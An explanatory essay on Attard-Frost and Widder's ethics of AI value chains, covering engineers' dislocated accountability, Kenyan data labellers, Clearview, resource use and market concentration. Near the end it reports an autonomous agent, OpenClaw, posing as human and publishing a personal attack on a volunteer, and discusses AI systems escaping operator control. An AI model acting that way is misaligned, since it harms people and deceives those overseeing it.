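# Blair Attard-Frost and David Gray Widder on the Ethics of AI Value Chains

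## What an AI value chain is and how it differs from a supply chain

An AI value chain is the pattern of exchanges through which people and organisations provide resources to an AI system or receive them from it. These resources include data, software, hardware, electricity, money, labour, knowledge and rules. Blair Attard-Frost and David Gray Widder propose the concept as a common frame for AI ethics in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (2023). They argue that researchers and governments should examine every person, group or organisation that supplies a system, receives something from it or bears its effects. Much existing work looks at a single model or developer.

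Attard-Frost was a doctoral candidate at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information when the paper came out. She draws on policy studies, feminist studies of science and technology, and service science, the study of how providers and customers create value together. Much of the paper's vocabulary comes from service science. Her University of Alberta profile now lists her as an assistant professor of political science, and the Canadian research funder CIFAR made her one of its AI chairs in 2026. Widder earned his doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Cornell Tech. In *The iSchool Welcomes Prof. David Gray Widder* (2025), the University of Texas at Austin's School of Information announced that he would join as an assistant professor that December. The joint paper builds on *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply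 Chain* (2022), for which Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers.

Attard-Frost and Widder posted the paper as a preprint in July 2023 and revised it in October 2023 and September 2024. *Big Data & Society* published it in 2025. Attard-Frost's September 2023 summary of the first version described the project in its subtitle as "Integrating and Expanding AI Ethics Research, Practice, and Governance".

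### The complaint about AI ethics guidelines

By 2023, governments, companies and campaign groups had published many ethical principles and checklists for AI. Attard-Frost and Widder start from the claim that these often fail to prevent harm to society and the environment. They cite Hagendorff (2020), who reviewed 22 major guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, asked whether such documents affect the decisions of people who work on AI, and answered, "No, most often not." Hagendorff's explanation was that ethics has no enforcement mechanism.

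Attard-Frost had already identified a different problem with the guidelines, which concerns what they cover. *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, De los Ríos and Walters, 2022) used a semi-systematic review (a structured search that does not try to collect every document) to examine 47 guidelines and sort their contents by theme. Guidelines usually apply the principles of fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency to algorithms. The review looked for passages that applied these principles to the businesses behind the algorithms. Fairness in an algorithm might mean that a model makes no more errors about one ethnic group than another. For a business, it might mean that a dominant firm does not use its size to shut out competitors.

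They found 11 such themes, including fair markets, outside oversight and when a company may keep information secret. The review's main finding, however, was that the guidelines dealt overwhelmingly with automated decisions and that the political and economic effects of business practices were "greatly underrepresented". In her own account of the study, Attard-Frost (2022) writes that the harmful practices that came up most often were making decisions based on speculative benefits, advertising ethics for competitive advantage, extracting value unsustainably and disclosing information selectively. She also mentions Google's dismissal of the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, which an audit of a Google model's training images and error rates would not reveal.

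The review is good evidence of what the guidelines leave out, but much weaker evidence that the omissions explain the failures, since a study of documents cannot show whether a company with a broader guideline would have behaved any better. If Hagendorff is right about enforcement, a longer list of topics would go unenforced too. Adding topics also raises the question of where to stop. Hundreds of guidelines now exist, according to *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026), which criticizes them for leaving out animals. Attard-Frost and Widder needed a principle for deciding what to include, and they took it from theories of value chains.

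### From Porter's firm to networks of exchange

The management scholar Michael Porter gave the first detailed account of a value chain in 1985. His model divides a firm's work into five primary activities (bringing in materials, making the product, sending it out, selling it and servicing it) and four support activities (purchasing, developing technology, managing staff and running the firm's general infrastructure). Each activity turns inputs into more valuable outputs. In a bakery, for example, flour arrives, bakers turn it into bread, and drivers take the bread to shops. Each step moves the product further downstream, towards the customer. Purchasing staff and the payroll office support all of these steps.

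Researchers in strategic management and economic geography later applied the idea to production that crosses company and national borders. They described this production as global value chains, or as global production networks when they focused more on the many connections between firms and places. Some now study digital platforms in the same way.

The service scientists whom Attard-Frost and Widder follow treat value as a preference that people form through their dealings with one another, whereas mainstream economics generally treats it as something that an observer can measure and price. A music lesson, for example, has no value until a pupil takes part in it, and the pupil, the teacher and the parent who pays may each judge its value differently. A single line from producer to customer looks too simple when value depends on several parties, so service scientists began to write about value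 networks. Actors in these networks carry out "resourcing activities", in which they provide, exchange and combine resources such as data, labour or money in the hope of creating value together.

Some of these theorists think the network should replace the chain. Others keep both, and treat a chain as a stretch of the network along which the same exchanges happen repeatedly. In 2018, for example, Lim and colleagues described a "data-value chain" that runs from collecting data through analysing it to using the resulting information, with many actors in different settings at each stage. Attard-Frost and Widder also keep both. In the October 2023 version of their paper, they define value chains as "linear networking structures that enable resourcing activities to occur", and AI value chains as the "situated, patterned, and co-creative" structures through which AI systems receive resource inputs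 and actors receive resource outputs.

Each adjective in that definition names a property of resourcing activities. Situatedness means that an activity takes place in a particular context. Labelling photographs for a salary at a research group is a different activity from labelling them at home for a few cents each, even if the labels are identical. Pattern means that an activity is regular enough in time, place and organisation to recur, as a monthly software update does and a stray email between two engineers probably does not. Value co-creativity means that several interdependent actors produce the activity together but perceive and value it differently. A researcher who maps a value chain therefore cannot treat customer satisfaction or price as the measure of what the chain produces.

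### One camera system, drawn twice

To see how a value chain differs from a supply chain, suppose a power plant installs perimeter cameras with software that detects people and alerts a guard.

Viewed as a supply chain, the system has four links. University researchers publish a method for detecting people in images. Volunteers implement the method in an open-source library, a package of code that anyone may reuse. An integrator, a company that assembles systems from existing parts, combines the library with cameras and an alarm. The plant buys the result. Components move in one direction, each party needs to know only what the previous one delivered, and the chain ends with the guard at the screen. Attard-Frost and Widder similarly describe supply chains as a linear set of tasks that make a system usable and that stop at the end user. Following the marketing scholars Stephen Vargo and Robert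 Lusch, they associate supply chains with an economic logic centred on tangible products and separate transactions, and value chains with one centred on exchange and relationships.

The same system drawn as a value chain is larger, and some of its arrows point the other way. The cameras are again invented, but the kinds of resource are ones that Attard-Frost and Widder name. Money moves upstream from the plant to the integrator, and perhaps on to the library's volunteers as sponsorship. Knowledge also moves upstream. If foxes keep setting off the alarm, the guard tells the integrator, an engineer there reports the fault to the volunteers, and the next release of the library handles foxes better for every other customer. Before any of this, workers drew boxes round thousands of human figures so that the software could learn to recognise people. Data centres used electricity and water to train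 it. Miners extracted the metals in the cameras and processors, and ships burned fuel to deliver them.

Contractors arriving for a shift and walkers on the footpath beyond the fence supply the system's most important input, their own images, and most of them never agreed to do so. The supply chain drawing leaves them out because they neither make nor buy a component. In the value chain they are actors, and their view of the system counts as part of what it produces. The plant's manager may value the cameras as cheap security, while a walker may see them as a reason to take another path. Situatedness also matters, because the same library used in cameras on the fence of a migrant detention centre would raise different questions, even with its code unchanged.

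### Whether the difference lies in the word

Attard-Frost and Widder say that regulators and policy researchers wrongly treat "value chain" and "supply chain" as interchangeable. They have a reasonable case against some of the literature, pointing to studies of "AI", "algorithmic" and "data" supply chains that follow data downstream and leave out energy, water and minerals. But their distinction is not a very accurate account of how people generally use the words.

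Attard-Frost and Widder's own definition is part of the trouble, because they fault the supply chain for being linear and then, in the October 2023 text, define value chains as linear structures too. Their camera-system map differs from the four-link version in features such as the upstream flows and the many parties with different views, but these features come from the value network that contains the chain.

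Other writers use "supply chain" to cover nearly everything Attard-Frost and Widder want to include. Some count outsourced labour, mineral extraction and electronic waste. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Cobbe and colleagues, whom Attard-Frost and Widder list among the narrower accounts, connect responsibility with a system's political and economic environment as well as its technical design. In *The Politics of AI Systems Are Inextricable from Their Supply Chains*, Gansky (2025) describes how arguments over the politics of a digital tool became arguments over where its training data had come from. Gansky also stresses that digital production is always situated within chains of dependency, which is very close to the first property in Attard-Frost and Widder's definition.

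Widder's own work also uses the term "AI supply chain". It appears in the titles of his dissertation and his paper with Nafus, although his paper with Attard-Frost credits the Nafus paper with reaffirming the distinction between supply chains and value chains. In *Thinking Upstream*, Widder and Wong (2023) argue that policy must treat AI ethics "as a supply chain problem". They open with the children who sewed Nike's running shoes in the early 1990s. Nike at first denied responsibility for the conditions in its suppliers' factories and accepted it only under public pressure. Here "supply chain" covers labour and the treatment of people far from the customer. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder calls value chains a "related concept", which seems the more accurate description.

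In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) define AI supply chains as "networks of outsourced models, data, and tooling", so they already treat a supply chain as a network. They instead contrast AI supply chains with conventional ones, which they say have a modularity that AI supply chains lack. Modularity means building from self-contained parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Widder and Nafus, by contrast, present modularity as a central feature of AI production. Readers therefore cannot assume that "AI supply chain" describes the same kind of structure in each paper.

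The choice of term may itself affect practice. In a literature survey in *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster (2025) names "modularity and the supply chain metaphor" as one of four common barriers to responsible practice. An engineer who thinks of AI development as a supply chain may stop thinking about a component after passing it on. But the term "value chain" does not prevent a narrow focus either. Attard-Frost and Widder report that industry authors writing about AI value chains focus mostly on efficiency and productivity, and that when these authors discuss ethics, they consider only datasets, models and computing power. In 2023 the Canadian government proposed amendments to its draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act that aimed to place duties throughout the "AI value chain", yet the amended framework included none for hardware.

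A further objection applies to both terms. Donia and colleagues (2024), in *Lifecycles, pipelines, and value chains*, treat the three approaches in their title as ways of mapping the activities involved in an AI system. After a study embedded in a project to build a physiotherapy tracker, they warn that such maps can draw attention away from the events and conflicts over values that shape the important decisions. In the camera example, a complete diagram of flows might show the footage leaving the footpath but omit the meeting where someone decided to point the cameras beyond the fence.

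Most of Attard-Frost and Widder's case therefore depends on how much people examine, and a broad enough supply chain study would satisfy it. Value co-creativity requires more than breadth. An analyst could add the labellers, the mines and the walkers to a supply chain diagram, record each as a source of inputs, and still judge the system by whether it gives the plant good security for its money. On their account, the analyst also has to find out what the labellers and the walkers think the system is worth.

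## Why engineers pass responsibility along the chain

The argument for studying whole value chains assumes that people who build AI systems do not already look far beyond their own part of the work. The main evidence comes from Widder and Nafus, who posted their interview study as a preprint in September 2022 and published it in *Big Data & Society* in 2023. They asked their 27 participants which ethical problems they felt able and obliged to address.

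The group included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, four researchers at three universities, and seven contributors to six open-source projects. All but one were men. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals, and interviewed each for 30 minutes to two hours. Participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought someone outside their team should deal with it.

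### Three engineers

Participants pictured a line from general research down to a finished product, and believed that developers gain control over a system's effects as its possible uses narrow. An academic researcher near the top had helped devise a new way to optimise machine-learning models and liked that its applications were "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked whether any use would concern him, he could think only of the general ways people abuse machine learning. Widder and Nafus reply that a better optimiser also makes a harmful system work better. They are right, but the same is true of a faster processor, and the researcher cannot yet tell from this what he should do differently.

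An engineer in the middle of the chain was assembling machine-translation demonstrations from an open-source framework and existing models. He declined full responsibility for the framework because he had not written it, although he could have checked it for problems. He knew that translations could be biased and expected the next engineer to know this too, and he placed final responsibility with the client who deploys the service. Widder and Nafus did not think he was making excuses. He had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be of much use to research on ethics.

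The technical lead of a company that makes virtual-reality services for defence clients worked closer to the user. His company vetted its customers, and he could name specific dangers, such as that someone might reverse-engineer the product and insert material encouraging suicide. But with no engineer further down the chain, he passed responsibility to colleagues. Program managers dealt with the customers, and he was glad that this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. He also distrusted Facebook, whose Oculus headsets and platform his product depended on, and compared the arrangement to building on sand.

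### How modularity separates knowledge from power

Programmers have built large systems from modules since the 1970s. Each module hides its inner workings, so a team can change its own part without consulting the rest, which makes the work easier to divide. Teams then come to see themselves as responsible for what happens inside their module, and what happens to its output as someone else's responsibility.

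As a result, the people who learn of a harm often cannot prevent it. If a clinic adopts the translation system and it garbles symptoms described in a regional dialect, the receptionist sees the errors but cannot retrain the model. The engineer who assembled the demonstration could have tested other models, but he doesn't see the errors because he never meets a patient.

Widder and Nafus heard real cases of this from their participants. A student building cancer-detection software did not know how the images in his dataset were made, or even what the X-ray machine looked like. At one company, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, although a user experience researcher there pointed out that he was the one who talked to customers. Another participant knew all the clients of his company's software framework, but expected to lose track of them once there were 10,000. The same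 separation is a problem for lawyers, and Jennifer Cobbe told the University of Cambridge (2023) that it is hard to identify which actors might be responsible when a system fails or breaks a rule.

Engineers still do some ethical work under this arrangement, especially on bias and privacy, which have attracted publicity and legislation and which they can treat as separate tasks. One military AI researcher worried more about statistical bias in the weapons than about whom his customers would aim them at. Teams often gave the remaining paperwork to contractors. Widder and Nafus call what accumulates "ethical debt", a term they take from Casey Fiesler and Natalie Garrett for flaws that developers leave for others to deal with later. One contractor, for example, complained that he had to complete ethics tasks that his temporary team had left undone.

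Modularity is probably not the only cause. Widder and Nafus acknowledge the role of profit, and one participant feared that raising ethics with every customer would drive more customers away. The interviews cannot show how much would change if a company reorganised its code but kept the same sales targets.

One case does support their explanation. A client asked an engineer's team for "object tracking" in a garment factory. The engineer looked through the videos, and may have been the only person who had. She saw people working from six in the morning to nine at night and realised that the software would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

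### Answering from one's own position

Ethics checklists tend to be written as if an engineer could see the whole chain. Widder and Nafus prefer the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea of located accountability, in which people are responsible for technology from within their own position and working relationships and don't have to foresee everything. The engineers' task is then to find out who supplies their work, who uses it, and what they can make easier or harder from their position.

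A participant who supplied face-detection tools had already done something like this. He removed parts of the tools that would have made it too easy to adapt them for facial recognition, which identifies whose face is in a picture rather than just whether there is one. He admitted that anyone with enough skill could still train a recognition model, but it would take more work.

Widder and Nafus sketch three kinds of remedy, which differ in how much modularity they keep. The least disruptive works within the existing modules. Managers would decide which parts of the ethics work belong to developers and which to sales, legal or user experience staff. Each team would add what it knows to a model card, a document that describes a model's uses and limitations and travels with it from firm to firm. Companies could adopt this easily, but it gives people outside the chain no say, and it leaves regulators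 and journalists to deal with any harm that does not fit into someone's module.

Companies could also strengthen the connections between modules through contracts, harder questions from customers and open discussion of past incidents. Some software licences already forbid harmful uses, which discourages misuse but doesn't fully prevent it. The face-detection engineer's change is another example of strengthening these connections.

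The most radical remedy is to abandon modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. Widder and Nafus's example is Mary Gray's work with community health workers in North Carolina. Her team met with them weekly for 19 months, then every two weeks for another six, and the resulting software was a patient intake form. This process makes it much harder for anyone to disown a harm. It is also slow, and even such a project probably needs compilers and libraries that strangers wrote for general use.

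Widder and Nafus present these as possibilities and do not test them. Strengthening the connections seems the most practical of the three, since engineers and customers can start by using powers they already have. But it would do little for people who are neither engineers nor customers.

### When the component works as intended

*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) found that better components would not solve the problem either. The study interviewed 11 members of a project that makes deepfake software, which puts one person's face on another's body in a video. The project's leaders publicly opposed non-consensual pornography, banned people who asked for help making it and refused to support unethical uses. But they had released the code under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose, and most participants believed that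 this left them with little control.

Widder and colleagues distinguish implementation harms, which better code or data can fix, from use harms, which remain when the software does exactly what its makers intended. Open code helps with implementation harms because users can inspect it. One participant recalled that someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed-source deepfake app. But open code also gives abusers the program, and a face-swapping program with no bugs and equal accuracy for every skin tone is a better tool for making pornography of women who never agreed to it.

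The two kinds of harm lie on a continuum, because design affects use. One participant thought that built-in restrictions would stop many casual abusers, even if good programmers could remove them. The project's leaders feared that users would copy the code and set up a rival community without ethical rules. Other participants were reassured by how hard it was to make a convincing fake. That difficulty was likely to lessen, since the leaders were working to improve realism, and the subtitle of *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) refers to "the rise of accessible non-consensual deepfake image generators".

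A project leader's remark about crash reports does not fit the modularity argument well. The reports sometimes showed him that people were using his software for pornography. He conceded that he could ban them, but he tried not to read those details because he wanted the reports for fixing bugs. He had the knowledge and some power to act on it, but his belief about what his job was and what open source requires held him back. A better flow of information would not change that belief by itself.

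### What later work adds

Twenty-seven interviews can show how engineers reason, but not how common each view is. The sample came partly from contacts and referrals, so it may favour people with similar outlooks, and it included almost no women. What participants told researchers may also differ from what they do at work.

Widder and Nafus posted the preprint two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many firms have since built products on a few large models that run on the providers' servers. These providers can monitor and refuse requests, as a participant in the deepfake study observed about server-based apps that filtered nude pictures. They therefore have less excuse than an open-source volunteer for saying that they cannot control what customers do.

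Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, tested whether information and good design are preserved along the chain. Their first case is a hiring tool that combines models from several firms and must explain its decisions. Each firm estimates how much its own model's output changes when an input changes slightly, and the last firm multiplies the estimates together. If three models each double a change, the true combined effect is eightfold. If every firm overestimates its model's effect by a tenth, the result is about 10.6, which is a third too high. With five firms, the result is 61 per cent too high.

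Hopkins and colleagues prove a general version for random errors in a straight chain of *d* models. The expected squared error can grow in proportion to *C* to the power *d* − 1, where *C* is a constant that depends on the models and the size of the errors. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, longer chains gave less faithful explanations. Applicants who followed these explanations would have had to change more about themselves to reverse a rejection than applicants who followed an explanation of the whole system.

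The second case concerns inherited design choices. Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. They first trained base models under fairness rules that limited, with varying strictness, how much a bird's background could affect the result, and then fine-tuned them under further rules. Downstream developers could undo a base model's fairness rule, but doing so compromised their other aims. The stricter the original rule, the worse the trade-off they faced between accuracy and fairness, and the upstream rule mattered more than the one they chose themselves. Hopkins and colleagues stress that this is not an argument against fairness, since any early design choice might have such effects.

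Neither experiment involved real supply chains or large language models, and neither provides evidence about how engineers behave. But they undermine the translation engineer's assumption that the client can deal with bias at the end. Hopkins and colleagues compare conventional modules to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when connected, and AI components to ingredients in a blended soup. Engineers may organise their work as if AI components stayed separate, but a fine-tuned model mixes the effects of everything that went into it.

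In the stakeholder analysis *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), Hopkins and a different group of colleagues ask what happens after a harm. They imagine hospitals that use one firm's software to transcribe doctors' speech and another's to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After an update, the transcription software makes more mistakes on a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The sepsis predictions get worse, doctors respond late to high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis firm, which may not know that the transcription changed.

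The hospitals might stop the harm, have it repaired, seek compensation or prevent a recurrence. Each response has to be feasible, and the parties must agree to it or be forced to accept it. If one company owns the whole chain, it can trace and fix the fault more easily, but it has little reason to admit the fault, and hospitals may be unable to reject one product in the bundle. In a competitive market, a hospital can switch to another sepsis model, but that model may rely on the same faulty transcription. The analysis is hypothetical and includes no interviews or fieldwork, but it shows a limit of Widder and Nafus's account, because a company can have both the knowledge and the power to fix a fault and still leave the injured party without a remedy.

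Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, go further and argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try. They identified 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other specialists. One engineer imagined AI developers making the same excuse as a manufacturer that blames its supplier: "I am just using someone else's component." The translation engineer reasoned similarly. The study offers useful support from different interviews, but that support is not fully independent because the study also cites Widder and Nafus on how responsibility spreads across organisations. Nguyen and colleagues add that practitioners are often unaware of the standards that apply to them, a problem the 15 papers had missed.

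Nguyen and colleagues then applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library. The agent presented itself as human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. OpenClaw is a single case, and they concede that the count may be unusually high because the system is so autonomous.

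Their own analysis also qualifies the claim about effort. They place the conditions on a scale, and only those that rest on an AI system's inability to understand or suffer consequences cannot be fixed. Clear job assignments can fix some of the others, and new liability rules might fix more. Even in the OpenClaw case, people had made choices they could answer for. The software's developers, for example, addressed the agent in the default template with the words "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", and they could have written something else.

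## How the authors connect harms to actors and resources

The engineers Widder interviewed knew that AI could do harm but tended to lose track of harms beyond their own part of the work. In their joint paper, Attard-Frost and Widder instead start with a broad list of ethical concerns about AI and record which actors and resourcing activities each one involves.

### From a typology to an inventory

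The list comes from a typology that Bernd Stahl, who studies the ethics of computing, published with colleagues in 2022. It contains six benefits of AI, such as greater efficiency, and eight types of harm with 30 sub-types. One type, "control of data", covers privacy, security, integrity and the misuse of personal data. The typology also includes five "metaphysical issues", such as superintelligence and machine consciousness. Attard-Frost and Widder chose it for its breadth, since other typologies divide harms more finely or cover only one kind of model.

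They first wrote down actors and activities for each concern, then used these entries as keywords in Scopus, ScienceDirect and Google. To qualify, a source had to describe in detail both a concern on the list and the actors and activities behind it. It also had to come from a scholarly journal, a government body, or a researcher or journalist with expertise in AI ethics. They went on adjusting the keywords until they could illustrate the whole inventory, which took 67 sources. The inventory has ten rows, and three of them, shortened, look like this:

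| Concern | Some of the actors | Some of the resourcing activities | Number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of data | Data subjects, data brokers, model developers, cloud providers | Obtaining consent, scraping, buying and selling data | 16 |
| Economic issues | Workers, employers, technology companies, nations | Hiring and monitoring workers with AI, distributing profits, forming unions | 13 |
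| Broader societal issues | Police, armed forces, data centre operators, hardware manufacturers | Buying AI for police and military use, mining, using energy and water, disposing of electronic waste | 11 |

Attard-Frost and Widder offer this as an illustration and do not claim to have covered the literature. It shows that their vocabulary can describe a wide range of concerns. They stopped searching once every entry had support, so it cannot show how common or severe a harm is. For example, the fact that there are 16 sources on data and 11 on broader societal issues is not evidence that privacy is a bigger problem than war or climate change.

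The procedure also makes it easy to miss a harm that Stahl's typology leaves out. None of the 30 sub-types is about working conditions, for example, so a news report on traumatised data labellers appears under reliability and economic issues. The rows also do not show how their entries are connected. The row on broader societal issues puts police services, data centre operators and social media companies in one cell and mining, shipping and filter bubbles in another. Readers have to work out for themselves who does what to whom, which a value chain analysis is supposed to show.

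The benefits get much less attention. All six share one row with eight sources, and Attard-Frost and Widder cite every source for a limit or a harm. They argue that existing injustices "warrant an assumption" that a system which helps some people will hurt others. That assumption may often be true, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether a particular diagnostic tool does more good than harm.

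### Labelling text in Nairobi

Attard-Frost and Widder give one sentence to the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI. Their source, Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), has enough detail to connect the harms to actors and resources.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, some describing child abuse, suicide and torture, to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled the passages so that OpenAI could train a tool to keep similar text away from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama put their pay at $1.46 to $3.74 and said that the $12.50 also had to cover offices, benefits and supervisors.

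The workers had to read abusive text to make the chatbot less abusive for users. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said that the job had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time. Attard-Frost and Widder write that "many" of the workers suffered psychological harm, but four interviews are too few to establish this. The evidence on pay is stronger because Perrigo also saw payslips and contracts.

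Both companies could have improved the working conditions. OpenAI chose the material and agreed the price, and could have insisted on limits to what each person read. It told Perrigo it had believed such limits were in place, and said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. Sama set the wages and ran the counselling.

Instead, the work stopped. In February 2022 Sama collected 1,400 images for a separate OpenAI project, some of which were classed as child sexual abuse in a billing document. Sama said it cancelled all its OpenAI contracts because of requests for illegal content, while OpenAI called the matter a miscommunication. Employees said managers had given them a different reason, *TIME*'s recent exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid tasks and others lost their jobs. One labeller recalled telling managers that the work was "a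 way to provide for our families". An analyst who recorded only the trauma would miss that some workers wanted to keep the job.

Workers have since gained some power. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators working for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The same year, a Kenyan labour court ruled that a claimant could sue Meta in Kenya over Sama's moderation work for Facebook, even though Meta is not registered there. The Centre reports that Meta lost its appeal in September 2024. In *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Nothias described that case and two others against Meta as still under way in 2026. The suits do not concern OpenAI, and the rulings on jurisdiction do not settle whether Meta is liable, but the rulings make it harder for a client to avoid a local court by hiring through a contractor.

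The work is still insecure. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan labellers as still underpaid. HapaKenya (2026) reported that others at Sama had to label footage from Meta's camera glasses that showed bathroom visits and bank cards. Meta then ended a major contract, and in April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi. *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* (allAfrica) stresses how far Kenyan outsourcing depends on a few foreign clients. TIME (2026) reported that by November Sama was going into liquidation and citing the lawsuits. A client may have the most power over working conditions, but it can also leave, and then the workers lose their income.

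### From scraped photographs to police searches

Attard-Frost and Widder use Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to illustrate control of data. Clearview copied billions of images from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, and thousands of law enforcement agencies have used its software.

Suppose a wedding guest posts a photograph online with a waiter in the background. Clearview copies the picture and converts the waiter's face into a set of numbers. Years later, a detective uploads a still from a shop's security camera, and the software returns the wedding photograph as a match. Clearview receives public money for the search. The waiter receives nothing, never agreed to take part, and may not have an account on the site where the photograph was posted. If the match is wrong, he may have to prove that he was somewhere else.

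The site could try to block automated copying, the police could refuse to buy the service, and a regulator could order Clearview to delete the pictures. So far, action against Clearview has mostly restricted the company without closing it. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its face database to most American companies, but it could still sell to most police forces. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, but Clearview has no office in the European Union and called the decision unenforceable.

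In March 2025 an American judge approved a settlement that compensates people in Clearview's database for the use of their faces. It gives them a claim worth 23 per cent of the company instead of a fixed sum, so the waiter might now profit if Clearview sells more searches. The deal does nothing for people who wanted Clearview to stop, because it does not make the company change its practices. Several state attorneys general had objected partly for that reason.

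### Minerals, electricity and water

The inventory covers hardware from mining to disposal but gives no quantities. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) provide some for ChatGPT and its suppliers in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*. Nvidia, which designs the chips, traced the tantalum, tin and gold in its products to 259 companies. A very large data centre can use 11 to 19 million litres of water a day. A 2023 estimate put ChatGPT's water consumption at up to half a litre for every 5 to 50 prompts, or 10 to 100 millilitres each, though the models have changed since.

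Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's April 2026 report on International Energy Agency data. In November 2026 the agency projected that use would roughly double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, Asianet Newsable reported. AI facilities account for nearly 400 terawatt-hours a year of that increase, or about three quarters. The agency expects slow grid connections and equipment shortages to keep developers from building everything they have planned.

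The value chain approach is useful here because global totals show the scale of the problem but not who is harmed. Muldoon and colleagues describe activists in Chile who oppose new data centres in Santiago and others who oppose lithium mining in the Atacama Desert, which uses a great deal of water. A count of electricity use would include the data centres but miss the mines' effect on people's water.

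### What open models leave concentrated

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download and adapt them. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), which the joint paper cites under economic issues, Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that this does little to spread power. A small company can modify a published model, but training a rival from scratch takes many chips, huge datasets and people to prepare the data. Even running a model for many customers usually requires renting computers from a large cloud company. Much of the open software for building models also came from Meta and Google, which benefit when outside developers work in ways that suit their systems.

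Their argument is strongest on computing power. Muldoon and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for the most advanced AI chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two thirds of the world's cloud capacity. Large companies also support openness when it weakens a supplier. For example, Meta, Microsoft and Google back Triton, OpenAI's open-source programming language, which offers an alternative to Nvidia's software.

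Researchers can now measure some of this concentration. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published in November 2026, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford started with 36 model providers and ran automated web searches for each month since November 2022. A language model then extracted relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the team had 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. They tried to verify 50 relationships by hand and found 45 correct in every detail and one with an error, but could not check the other four.

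To measure concentration, they squared each company's share of the relationships and added up the results. Dividing 1 by this total gives the number of equally active companies that would produce the same concentration. If four companies each have a quarter of the relationships, the total is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and 1 divided by 0.25 is four. The dataset's 740 companies dealing in computing hardware are as concentrated as about 18 equally active ones. The figures are 28 for the 1,204 companies dealing in models and 38 for the 559 dealing in data.

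These results fit Widder, West and Whittaker's argument about computing power better than their argument about data, which is the least concentrated of the three. But the shares count publicly reported relationships, not how much money, computing power or data changes hands. A company that collects huge amounts of data and keeps it for itself would hardly appear. The team also concludes that concentration is rising, but they report that the number of equivalent equal companies has tended to rise, which suggests that concentration is falling.

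The gaps in the dataset also matter for ethics. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI appears in 35 documents from April 2026 alone, while a deal between xAI and the state of Mississippi to remove temporary power turbines appears in one. Attard-Frost and Widder had called for more quantitative research on real value chains, and this dataset provides it for companies. But the analysis excludes individual people, such as the labellers in Nairobi and the waiter in the photograph.

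### Whether superintelligence deserves study

The last row of the inventory covers Stahl's metaphysical issues. Attard-Frost and Widder say that the harms and benefits of these issues exist only in "speculative futures not meriting significant study".

Their main reason is that these worries extend existing problems. If a superintelligent system gathered resources and power for itself, they argue, the ethical issues would be comparable to those raised by people who do so now. Researchers can observe the present cases, so they should study those. Attard-Frost and Widder also agree with Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that people should disregard speculative concerns and attend to real harms. Elsewhere in the inventory they list "excessive funding of misdirected AI research projects" as a concern and cite an article about students' fixation on an AI apocalypse.

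Research money is limited, and some of the same measures may help with both kinds of problem. For instance, a rule that makes developers pay for damage could apply to a biased hiring tool and to a system that escapes its operators. But the row on metaphysical issues has only two sources, a talk by Gebru and Torres and an essay by Torres. Gebru and Torres both criticize people who worry about superintelligence. Since the review aims for breadth, it needed at least one source that defends the concern.

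The comparison with present inequality also leaves out loss of control. Even if everyone on Earth owned an equal share in an AI developer that paid its labellers well and ran on clean power, equal ownership would not help if its system ignored instructions and nobody could stop it. The inventory lists "hypothetical superintelligent agents" as actors and includes resources coming under their control, yet the discussion compares this with inequality between people, where somebody is still in charge. Machine consciousness raises a similar difficulty, because if a system could suffer, its treatment would matter however fairly people shared the benefits.

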